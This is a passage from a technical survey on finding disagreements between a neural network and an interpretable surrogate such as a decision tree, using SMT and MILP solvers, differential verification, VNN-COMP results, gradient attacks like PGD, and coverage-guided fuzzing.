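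An "unsat" from dReal is therefore a proof of agreement, but a "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. If the constraints require a gap of 0.1 and δ is 0.001, the candidate dReal returns may have a gap of only 0.099. The candidate may also satisfy the network's equations only approximately, and those errors can grow from layer to layer. If the analyst runs both models on the candidate and the gap is too small, the leaf is unresolved, and the next step is to try a smaller δ.

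### Any disagreement or the largest

To calculate the maximum deviation, the solver has to find the largest disagreement, not just any disagreement. In a leaf with value v, it maximizes f(x) − v, then v − f(x), and takes the larger result. Branch and bound needs only a small change. After finding a disagreement, the solver keeps searching and discards any subproblem whose relaxed solution can't beat the largest gap found so far. If time runs out, it can still report a range for the largest gap, such as 0.4 to 0.7.

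Finding the largest disagreement usually takes much more computation than finding any disagreement, because the solver must prove that no larger one exists. The loop then needs a proof on every iteration, not only the last.

The two searches also tend to return different points. Without an objective, a solver based on linear programming often stops at a corner of the region its constraints allow. That point may lie on the edge of the leaf, or its score may be exactly −m, so the network only just disagrees with the tree. A search for the largest disagreement returns the point where the network's output is furthest from the leaf's value, which may be an improbable combination of extreme feature values. An analyst who wants realistic applicants has to require them in the constraints, for example by keeping x close to someone in the records.

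### Models for which the largest disagreement is easy to find

Wei and colleagues worked out how hard it is to calculate the maximum deviation for several types of model. Two decision trees are the easiest case. Both are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other, so comparing their values in each overlap gives the maximum. A tree with 20 leaves and a tree with 30 have at most 600 overlaps.

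Generalized additive models are almost as easy. They add up a separate curve for each feature and may then convert the total to a probability. Inside one leaf of a tree, each feature can vary independently, so the highest total is the sum of each curve's highest point there. The work grows linearly with the number of features, and a tree with 20 leaves requires 20 maximizations and 20 minimizations.

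Ensembles of trees are harder. Wei and colleagues search for sets of mutually overlapping leaves, one from each tree. For trees the search hasn't reached yet, they assume the leaf that would make the deviation largest, which gives an upper bound. They can stop the search at any time and report a lower and an upper bound. For random forests trained on an income dataset, the upper bound fell as the number of trees increased, so adding trees did not increase the worst-case deviation.

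A neural network lacks these shortcuts because its units mix the features. Wei and colleagues also analysed searches that can only query a model. Their guarantee for one black-box model and one readable model was no better than for two black boxes. The guaranteed distance from the true maximum shrinks slowly as queries are added. Halving it takes roughly 16 times as many queries for a moderately difficult function (one with a "near-optimality dimension" of 2). A readable surrogate therefore helps an oracle much more if the oracle also has access to the network's weights.

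Their case studies compared decision trees with explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model. They searched for the inputs with the largest deviations within a chosen distance of records in the test data, then increased that distance. The inputs they found revealed three kinds of problem.

- On the income data, the worst points converged on capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759, where the additive model's curve had a strange dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact.
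- On mortgage data, the additive model gave some applicants a much higher chance of approval than the tree did. All of them had debt-to-income ratios above 52% and had requested preapproval, which the additive model weighted heavily. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might side with the tree.
- In another leaf, the tree gave every applicant a 65.2% chance of approval. The largest negative deviation among the original test records involved an income of 77,000 dollars and a property worth 415,000. Once the search could move even slightly away from the records, it went to incomes of at most 28,500 and a property value of 120,000, the edge of the leaf. Here the tree's single value was probably too crude.

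A surrogate has to imitate the network, so the analyst would correct the tree in all three cases and make it copy the strange dip. The points are still useful to a human reader because they show what the network does at the extremes.

### The 2021 benchmark

The clearest early comparison of exact methods for finding disagreements is a 2021 test in which Teuber and colleagues ran 900 searches on pairs of networks. Some pairs were for aircraft collision avoidance and had 5 inputs, and others recognized digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels. The team's own tool used path enumeration, which passes a whole set of inputs through both networks and splits the set whenever a ReLU unit could be either on or off. Both networks are linear within each final piece, so a linear program can find the largest gap between their outputs.

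| Method | Disagreements found within two minutes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Path enumeration | 890 of 900 | 2.7 s |
| MILP | 305 of 900 | 14.9 s |
| MILP without the initial bound calculation | 315 of 900 | 7.2 s |

Teuber and colleagues suspect that the MILP solver spent most of its time finding a first set of binary values that satisfied all the constraints. Skipping the bound calculation helped slightly. Tight bounds are most useful for discarding subproblems, so computing them may take more time than it saves when the solver needs only one disagreement.

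These results give no evidence that solvers find disagreements that random sampling misses. Teuber and colleagues sampled inputs at random, kept those on which the networks differed, and centred each search region on one of them. An oracle that only ran both networks on the centre of each region would therefore have scored 900 out of 900. The test measures how quickly a solver finds a disagreement whose location is easy to guess.

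The results for proofs of equivalence were more mixed. Path enumeration was faster on all four aircraft comparisons, taking between 85 and 327 seconds, while the MILP solver reached the three-hour limit on three of them. But MILP was faster on four of the five comparisons involving digits. Smaller tolerances made the proofs slower. The input regions were difficult for an early version of path enumeration, so neither tool's times are typical.

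### Verifiers that track the difference

VeryDiff, the tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), instead calculates bounds on each network's values and, layer by layer, on the difference between them. The advantage of bounding the difference is clearest for two identical networks whose outputs range from 0 to 2. Bounds on each network alone allow a difference of up to 2, because they don't reflect that both networks received the same input. A bound on the difference starts at 0 and stays there, since the weights are the same. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar example and extends the method to global robustness.

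VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons with other tools on proving that two networks' numerical outputs stay within a tolerance. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, was more than 300×.

VeryDiff had no such advantage in proving that two networks always choose the same label, and the paper argues that this is a basic limit of differential verification. A small difference in scores can change the label wherever a network's top two labels are nearly tied. The paper therefore proposes a weaker property that requires matching labels only where the network is confident. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries for this property than α,β-CROWN.

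The same idea suits surrogate trees. An ordinary tree's decision boundaries are only horizontal and vertical, so they can't exactly follow a diagonal boundary in the network, and some disagreements will always remain there. A larger margin m removes the nearly tied cases from the search, leaving the loop with inputs that the network classifies clearly and the tree gets wrong.

The speedups from differential verification don't transfer to trees, because they depend on two networks having similar weights and a tree has no weights. Within a leaf the tree's output is constant, so bounding the difference is no easier than bounding the network's output, and ordinary single-network verifiers are the relevant tools. Differential verification could help if the surrogate is a pruned copy of the network.

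### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests these verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that the condition holds throughout the region or return an input that violates it. The claim "the network approves everyone in this leaf" fits this format, with the leaf as the region and approval as the condition.

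*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 problems in the main track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which learns from conflicts as SMT solvers do, came second and settled 95% as many. The choice of tool makes a large difference, since NNV entered 15 of the 16 main benchmarks but settled only 43% as many problems as α,β-CROWN. The path-enumeration tool nnenum, which uses the same basic approach as the winner of the 2021 benchmark, finished sixth of seven.

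The best tools have converged on a similar design, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks. Other tools split the input box instead of the ReLU units, which works well when there are few inputs. This approach would suit a leaf defined by a handful of features.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives time limits that show the range of problems the organizers set. The times are averages where the limit varied or the report gives only a total.

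| Benchmark | Region to search | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | All states within bounds | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Part of the state space | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | One region of a simpler model | 4 | 203,000 | 900 s |
| Sentence classification | A box around variants of a sentence | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s |
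| CIFAR-100 images | Small changes to an image | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s |
| VGG16 images | Changes to one or more pixels | About 150,000 | 138 million | 1,200 s |

The parameter counts can be misleading, because the problems for the largest network cover only inputs close to particular images. The collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, are a better guide to what is feasible for a tree on tabular data. At 116 seconds per leaf, a 20-leaf tree could take up to 39 minutes per iteration of the loop if the leaves run one after another.

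The taxiing benchmark, LinearizeNN, is the closest to a real surrogate check. Its designers approximated a neural network controller with linear models, each covering one region of the input space. The verifier must show that the network stays within a fixed band around the linear model in each region, which is the same strategy as solving one leaf at a time. The competition's older file format couldn't express conditions linking inputs to outputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The format introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one problem, which should make such comparisons easier to write.

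The share of problems a solver can settle depends on how the benchmark's designers chose them. For CIFAR-100, they removed cases that a basic bounding method could prove, and for another image benchmark they also removed cases that a gradient attack could break. Konstantin Kaulen ran a less selective test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 (5%) unresolved, with the share ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. Kaulen had trained these networks to have provable guarantees, so ordinary networks of the same size may well be harder.

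The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. One benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Network size is therefore a poor predictor of solving time, and an analyst should time the solver on a few real leaves before committing to it.

Many of these tools also use inexact methods. NNV starts with sampling, and SuperSimple starts with a gradient search. If such a tool returns a disagreement, the exact part may never have run. Comparisons between solvers and oracles that need less compute should therefore record which component found each disagreement.

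### Numerical errors

MILP solvers and most neural network verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they may return a point on which the two models agree or report "none" when a disagreement exists.

Loose bounds make false disagreements more likely. A MILP solver typically accepts a binary variable as 0 if it is within about 0.00001 of 0. If U = 10,000, the inequality a ≤ U × b allows a unit to output 0.1 when it should output 0. A later layer can magnify that error until an agreement looks like a disagreement.

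A point can also be a disagreement on one computer and not on another. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the condition on one type of hardware but not when the organizers reran them elsewhere. They had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that fell short of violating the condition by up to 0.000001.

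| Tool | Wrong or missing answers, no tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance turned 433 claimed proofs into errors. Most came from SobolBox, which bases its "none" answer on sampled outputs and describes that answer as unsound. But the other tools' extra errors may not be mistakes. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening a condition changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original condition while another finds an input that violates only the loosened version.

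Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly inside the required region, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output exactly meets the condition for a counterexample, the counterexample counts as correct and can refute another tool's proof. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't refute a proof.

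A refinement loop can use a similar rule to check a returned point. The analyst should run both models on the point in the form people will use. If the point fails this check, the leaf remains unresolved, and the analyst can search again with tighter solver tolerances or a larger margin.

A false "none" is harder to catch because the solver returns no point to test. Teuber and colleagues saw a linear-programming solver give very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before, and sometimes return "infeasible" instead. To address this, they used 64-bit numbers and had a solver that uses exact fractions check a branch before discarding it.

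Problems with known answers can expose a faulty solver. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. Every problem in the 2025 version had one, so any claimed proof probably pointed to a bug. A refinement loop also produces such problems. Each stored counterexample is a point where an earlier surrogate disagreed with the network, so the analyst can give the solver the old surrogate's leaf again. If the solver reports no disagreement there, with the margin set no larger than the known gap, its other proofs are suspect too.

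## Gradient search and the disagreements it misses

Gradient search often finds a disagreement much sooner than a solver does, but when it finds none, the leaf may still contain one.

### The algorithm

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because the same steps can minimize a function instead. It needs an objective J(x) that rises as the input gets closer to a disagreement.

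1. Draw a random starting point in the region to search.
2. Run both models on the current point. If they disagree, return it and stop.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the input.
4. Move every feature by a step of size α in whichever direction increases J: x ← x + α × sign(∇J(x)).
5. Project the point back into the region. For a box, this means resetting any feature that has left its range to the nearest allowed value.
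6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of steps, such as 100, restart from a new random point.

Features need a common scale, because a step of 0.05 is large for a debt ratio and negligible for an income. If the analyst rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the region, 20 steps of 0.05 can cross it. The restarts matter because a single run often ends on a local peak where the models still agree. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists random starting points and repeated restarts among the tricks that make the attack more successful in practice.

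### Differentiable surrogates, trees and text

If the surrogate is differentiable, as a logistic regression is, the search can use the gradients of both models. For numerical outputs it ascends f(x) − g(x) and then, in a separate run, g(x) − f(x). Labels need a little more care. Suppose both models approve an applicant when their score is at least 0. The gap between the scores is a poor objective, since scores of 9 and 2 are far apart but both mean approval. A better choice is

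J(x) = min(s_f(x), −s_g(x))

where s_f is the network's score and s_g the surrogate's. It is positive only when the network approves and the surrogate refuses. Swapping the signs gives the objective for the opposite disagreement.

A tree has no useful gradient, so the search takes one leaf at a time and uses only the network's gradient. In a leaf that approves everyone, the search ascends −s_f(x) and stops when the network's score falls below 0. After each step, it moves any income or debt ratio outside the leaf's limits back to the nearest limit. With more than two labels, it takes one rival label at a time, as the MILP version does, and ascends that label's margin over the leaf's label. Categorical features can't move in small steps, so if there are only a few allowed combinations of categories, the analyst can run the search once for each.

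Text can't be changed in small steps, but a language network converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and the search can compute the gradient of J with respect to those vectors. Replacing a token with vector e by one with vector e′ should then change J by about (e′ − e) · ∇J. One backward pass gives the gradients for all positions, so for a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, the search can estimate the effects of about 600,000 replacements with little extra computation. The estimates are often wrong because replacing a token is a large change and the gradient describes only small ones. The search therefore uses them to rank the candidates, then runs the models on the best hundred or so to measure the actual change in J.

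This ranking is less useful for extracting automata. A string of 20 symbols from a four-symbol alphabet has only 60 single-symbol replacements, so trying them all is simpler. An automaton search also often has to insert or delete symbols, and the gradient doesn't directly estimate the effect of either change.

Searching the vectors directly avoids the ranking, but a disagreement found this way may not correspond to any text that the surrogate could read. Kaulen and colleagues describe the sentence-classification benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 as using the smallest box that contains the vectors of a sentence's variants. That box contains infinitely many points, far more than there are sentences.

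### Why thousands of restarts are cheap

Each step takes a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a run of 100 steps takes about as much as 300 plain queries to the network. By this measure, gradient search looks compute-intensive. A thousand restarts of 100 steps each take about as much compute as 300,000 queries, while the first sampling query in the earlier example needed 3,690.

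On a graphics processor, 1,000 restarts take little more time than one. The steps within a run have to follow one another, but the runs are independent, so 1,000 starting points can form the rows of a single matrix. The processor then handles each layer as one matrix multiplication and reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch. For a network the size of the collision-avoidance networks, with 13,000 parameters, 1,000 runs of 100 steps need about 8 billion arithmetic operations, which take less than a millisecond at 10 trillion operations per second. Starting the 100 successive rounds of computation takes longer than the arithmetic, and the number of rounds is the same for one run as for 1,000.

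Different leaves can share a batch too, if each row has its own limits and label. A tree with 20 leaves and 1,000 restarts per leaf gives 20,000 rows, which a small network can process easily. For an image network with more than 100 million parameters, a batch that large may not fit in memory.

### Where the finds lie

The stopping rule largely determines what kind of disagreement the search returns. If the search stops at the first disagreement, the point has only just crossed the network's decision boundary, and the network is nearly undecided about it. If the search keeps climbing, any feature whose gradient keeps the same sign ends up at the limit of its range. In the loan leaf, the result could be an applicant with an income of exactly 20,000 and a debt ratio of exactly 0.6. Such points are often in a corner of the leaf, where there may be no real applicants.

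J does not depend on the distribution D, so the search does not favor likely inputs. The analyst controls which inputs it finds mainly by choosing the starting points. Starting from real records and taking few steps keeps the results close to realistic applicants, but the search then misses disagreements far from any record. Starting uniformly within each leaf covers more of the region and returns more unusual points. The analyst can also subtract a penalty from J for distance from the nearest record, although a heavy penalty may make the search miss the disagreements that matter for the maximum deviation.

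### Flat and misleading gradients

The search stalls wherever the gradient is zero. If the network converts its score into a probability with a sigmoid, then at a score of 20 a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the probability to exactly 1 and computes a gradient of 0. Ascending the score instead of the probability avoids this. Other flat regions come from the network itself. If every ReLU unit in one layer outputs 0 throughout some part of the leaf, and no connection bypasses that layer, the output is constant there. Preprocessing can also flatten the output. If the software rounds incomes to the nearest thousand before passing them to the network, the gradient with respect to income is zero almost everywhere.

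Gradients can also be non-zero and still point the wrong way. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to disagreements that exist. This is dangerous in a refinement loop because a masked network looks just like one that agrees with the surrogate.

One remedy is to compute the gradient with a smooth function in place of the flat one, while still checking every candidate on the real network. Another is to search without gradients, as Croce and Hein (2018) do in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Their attack searches directly over the pieces of the input space on which a ReLU network is linear, which they argue makes it less vulnerable to defences that exploit how other attacks work. Some existing tools can also find counterexamples in networks with flat units. VNN-COMP 2025 included traffic-sign networks with units that output only −1 or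 +1, whose true gradient is zero wherever it exists, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 problems.

### Counting the misses on MNIST

The best way to measure what gradient search misses is to run a gradient-based attack and a complete solver on the same problems. The available counts of missed cases come from work on adversarial robustness, where the question is whether a small change to an input can make the network misclassify it.

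In the classic comparison, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran PGD and a MILP solver on the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others on which PGD had failed. For five of the networks, it determined whether an adversarial example existed for every image, so the number that PGD missed is exact. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts out of 10,000 images and leaves out images that the network misclassified without any change.

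| Network | ε | Images with an adversarial example | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

The overall error rates understate how often PGD misses an adversarial example. At ε = 0.1, the convolutional network's error rate under attack was 4.11% according to PGD and 4.38% according to the solver, but almost half of that 4.38% consists of images the network misclassified without any attack. Of the rest, PGD missed about one in nine. The solver took between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image on average for these five networks, so computing exact answers was practical.

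Tjeng and colleagues explain the misses in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which the search climbs to it. Each run succeeds with a probability equal to the share of the starting region that the basins cover. Gradient search is thus a form of random sampling that needs to hit the basin rather than the disagreement itself. This helps greatly when a small disagreement has a large basin, but not when the disagreement is isolated and the search objective is flat around it.

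The pattern of misses fits this explanation. PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when an adversarial example lay close to the original image. Its success rate dropped sharply when the nearest one was almost ε away, since adversarial examples then occupied only the outer edge of the region. Distance wasn't the only factor, because at the same distance PGD did worse on the networks that Tjeng and colleagues had trained to resist larger changes.

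*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows one such miss. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the network's label for an image of an eight, but a solver found a perturbation within the same limits that made the network label it a "two". The solver's example lay in a corner of the allowed region, and the gradients did not point towards it. PGD also tends to end up in corners, but an image with 784 pixels has 2^784 of them. A leaf with ten numerical features has only 1,024, so an analyst can test them all in one batch before starting the gradient search.

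### Counts from 2025

Comparisons between attacks and exact search are harder to find for newer networks and verifiers. Most leading tools run an attack before the exact search, and the tables of Kaulen and colleagues count each tool's counterexamples without showing which of the two found them. Two of the benchmarks still allow a comparison, because their designers had already used PGD to select the problems.

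One benchmark uses networks that predict operating settings for an electrical grid. The designers adjusted the allowed changes and the threshold for a violation until a simple PGD attack failed, and confirmed this for a fixed random seed. α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples in 5 of the 69 problems, proved that 58 had none, and left 6 unresolved. The weaker tool SobolBox found counterexamples in 3, so at least some of those disagreements didn't require an exact search.

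The other benchmark uses small vision transformers, and its designers ran a much stronger PGD attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They discarded every image on which the attack succeeded or a basic bounding method gave a proof. None of the three verifiers that entered this benchmark found a counterexample among the 200 remaining problems. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them, so PGD had missed nothing there. A PGD attack this strong may therefore miss very little on some networks, but the other 75 problems are unresolved and could contain counterexamples it missed.

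SobolBox's results give a rough idea of how the number of inputs affects this kind of search. The method spreads sample points evenly over the region, then improves the best ones with a local optimizer. The table covers benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN settled every problem, so the total number of problems with a counterexample is known.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems with a counterexample | Found by SobolBox |
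|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Image generator | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 43 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 647 | 215 |
| Logic puzzles | 2–100 | 50 | 10 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 23 | 15 |

SobolBox found 77 of 83 counterexamples in the benchmarks with at most six inputs, and 240 of 720 in the other three. Input count is only part of the reason. The logic puzzles were designed so that a counterexample must have every input equal to exactly 0 or 1, so the counterexamples take up no volume. SobolBox is also a weak stand-in for PGD, because it looks for the extremes of the network's outputs and doesn't directly increase the margin between two labels. A well-designed gradient search would probably do better on sentence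 classification, where the label changes as soon as one score exceeds the other.

### What carries over to surrogates

A leaf check has the same form as a robustness problem, with the leaf in place of the small box around an image, so in both cases the search fails when no starting point lands in the right basin. The percentages probably don't carry over, since some differences between the two problems would raise them and others would lower them.

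Leaves are usually much larger than the boxes in robustness tests. The network can change its behaviour many times within a leaf, so the search has more local peaks to get stuck on. This problem hardly matters early in the loop, because a crude tree disagrees with the network over broad regions that almost any search would hit. Misses become important near the end, when the remaining regions of disagreement are small and the analyst wants to know whether to stop.

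On the other hand, tabular data often has few features, which makes the search easier. Tjeng and colleagues also studied mainly networks trained to resist small input changes. Such training removes many of the adversarial examples that gradient search finds easily, so those that remain may be unusually hard to find. Most target networks have had no such training, so PGD may miss a smaller share of their disagreements with the surrogate.

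The robustness counts are a weaker guide for differentiable surrogates, because the surrogate's curvature can add local maxima to J. They are almost no use for automata, because the inputs are strings and there is no box to search.

### Whether a stronger attack would close the gap

More restarts, better step sizes or a mixture of methods might find some of the disagreements that plain PGD misses, and the vision-transformer results give this some support. But extra restarts help little when the basins that lead to disagreements are very small. If the basins cover 0.001% of the starting region, 1,000 restarts will all miss them 99% of the time, and it takes about 300,000 restarts to bring that chance down to 5%.

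Making better use of each run can help more than adding runs. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) combines gradient steps with bounds on the network's output over the region around the current point. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, its average relative improvement over PGD was 47%. An experiment with 100,000 random starting points also showed that PGD was not the strongest possible gradient-based attack. For two-layer ReLU networks, *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) replaces the gradient search with a relaxed optimization problem and rounds its solution to an input. This method found adversarial examples in 30% of the cases where PGD had failed. Both results show that stronger attacks recover some of PGD's misses, and that a failed PGD attack was poor evidence of agreement.

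A fixed step can jump over a narrow pocket. A step of 1% of the box's width will usually pass over a pocket one tenth as wide as the step, even if the gradient points straight at it. Starting with large steps and shrinking them addresses this, provided the search is near the pocket by the time the steps become small.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) provide the hardest test of the objection in *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with planted counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen points while classifying the surrounding regions correctly. During training, they repeatedly attacked each network and corrected every error the attacks found except the planted ones. They then attacked each region with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble that includes PGD with automatic step sizes and a gradient-free random search.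 Together, the attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

The networks were fairly small, and four of them had just ten inputs. In those four, 31 of the 40 planted counterexamples survived. Zhou and colleagues measured the hidden points' distance from the decision boundary on two networks. It averaged less than 0.001, in regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction, so the pockets of error were tiny compared with the space around them.

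Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to defeat attacks and kept only the points that attacks missed, so the miss rate doesn't show how often attacks miss disagreements in ordinary networks. It does rule out the claim that enough restarts and a good ensemble will always find a disagreement in a small network. Most exact verifiers also failed to find most of the hidden points within 100 seconds. On a later version of the benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 problems, NeuralSAT for 30, and CORA for none. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, however.

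### Giving an empty search a statistical meaning

When gradient search finds no disagreement, that result alone does not bound how common disagreements are. An analyst can get such a bound with little extra computation by starting the search from fresh, independent draws from D and testing each one before the first gradient step. These tests are a plain random sample, so 3,690 restarts give the same guarantee as the first sampling query with ε = 0.001. The gradient steps can only increase the chance of finding a disagreement.

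The guarantee no longer holds if the starting points are uniform within each leaf. For small networks, a mixed batch is a reasonable compromise. A few thousand rows start from D to support the stopping rule, and the same number are spread evenly over the leaves to look for disagreements that D would rarely produce.

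## Coverage-guided fuzzing and whether coverage finds disagreements

Coverage-guided fuzzing works without gradients, using only random changes to inputs and a record of the internal states the network has already reached. Researchers disagree about whether tracking these states finds more counterexamples than random changes alone.

### The fuzzing loop

The fuzzer maintains a growing list of inputs, called the corpus.

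1. Fill the corpus with seeds, such as 500 real loan applications on which the network and the surrogate agree.
2. Pick an input from the corpus.
3. Mutate it at random, for example by raising the income by 3%, and keep the result inside X.
4. Run both models on the mutant. If they disagree, report it.
5. If they agree, compute the mutant's coverage. Add the mutant to the corpus if it reaches anything new, and discard it otherwise.
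6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 lets small changes accumulate, since the fuzzer can mutate inputs that are already mutants. Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz favours inputs added to the corpus recently. An input's weight in the draw falls by a factor of e for each unit of time since it was added, so the search tends to keep extending the newest line of mutants. Choosing inputs uniformly also worked, but more slowly.

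TensorFuzz can also mutate text by deleting, inserting or replacing one random character, which avoids the difficulty of using gradient search on strings.

### What counts as new coverage

The oldest signal is neuron coverage, from *DeepXplore* (2017), which searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Write aₙ(x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. A set of inputs T covers the neuron if at least one of them pushes its activation above a threshold t:

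NC(T) = (number of neurons with aₙ(x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

This signal runs out quickly. In a network with 300 neurons, at most 300 mutants can add coverage, because each must activate at least one new neuron. The real number is usually much smaller. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images cover nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. But in *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three MNIST networks, perhaps because of a stricter threshold.

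Later coverage criteria are harder to satisfy fully. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines the first four criteria in this table, where lowₙ and upₙ are the smallest and largest activations of neuron n on the training data.

| Criterion | A mutant adds coverage if |
|---|---|
| k-multisection | a neuron's activation lands in a new section, after dividing the range from lowₙ to upₙ into k sections |
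| Neuron boundary | a neuron goes below lowₙ or above upₙ for the first time |
| Strong activation | a neuron goes above upₙ for the first time |
| Top-k | a neuron is among the k most active in its layer for the first time |
| Surprise | its activations differ from those of the training data by an amount that falls in a new interval |

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen others published up to 2024.

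TensorFuzz looks at a whole vector of activations, a(x), instead of single neurons. It keeps a mutant if the nearest vector already in the corpus is more than a distance r away:

min over c in the corpus of ‖a(x) − a(c)‖ > r

The analyst has to choose r. If it is tiny, nearly every mutant counts as new, and if it is huge, none does.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed a criterion called NLC that has no threshold. For each layer l with mₗ neurons, it averages the absolute covariance over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, and then adds up the layers:

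NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢⱼ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

A mutant adds coverage if it raises this total, either by spreading out a neuron's activations or by making neurons vary together more strongly.

NLC can fall when tests are added, which is odd for a measure of coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron with activations of +10 and −10, whose variance is 100. Two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 lower the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±5 come first, all four count and the score ends at 62.5 instead of 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

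They accept that NLC could still guide a fuzzer, since fuzzing only requires a way to choose which mutants to keep. But NLC has no maximum, so the analyst can't use it to decide when to stop. They found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tested, so in practice NLC mostly measures variety in that layer, much like TensorFuzz when it tracks only the final activations.

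A badly tuned coverage criterion gives a fuzzer no guidance. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, neuron coverage at one threshold barely changed with new images. A fuzzer using it would keep almost no mutants and make only single changes to its seeds. Another criterion records which ten neurons are most active in each layer, and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced new patterns under it. A fuzzer using that criterion would keep every mutant and search at random.

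### Covering the network or covering the surrogate

All of these criteria describe the network. A surrogate tree has its own natural measure of coverage, the share of leaves that at least one input has reached. (Conformance testing applies a similar idea to the states of an automaton.)

Leaf coverage is easy to complete. Each leaf is a box, so the analyst can draw a point inside it, and 20 points cover a tree with 20 leaves. Fuzzing becomes useful when the analyst wants realistic inputs in every leaf, because it can start from real applicants' records and change them until they fall into leaves that contain few records.

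Covering every leaf is weak evidence that the network and the tree agree. Suppose the tree has 20 leaves and the network disagrees with it on 10% of the inputs in each. Testing one random input per leaf then finds no disagreement about 12% of the time. Disagreements within a leaf depend on how the network's output varies there, which leaf coverage doesn't measure.

Network coverage has the opposite problem. Two applicants may produce almost the same activations and get the same verdict from the network, yet fall on different sides of a split in the tree. A fuzzer that measures only network coverage may discard the second applicant before mutating it, even though it follows a different path through the tree.

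A combined rule would keep a mutant if its activations are new for the leaf it lands in, which amounts to a separate novelty search in each leaf. With 20 leaves, the corpus could grow up to 20 times as large, but the search would no longer discard a mutant in a rare leaf just because an input in another leaf had produced similar activations.

### TensorFuzz on a 16-bit copy

The published experiments closest to surrogate refinement compare a network with a compressed copy of itself. Like a surrogate, the copy stands in for the original, but it usually resembles the original far more than a small tree would.

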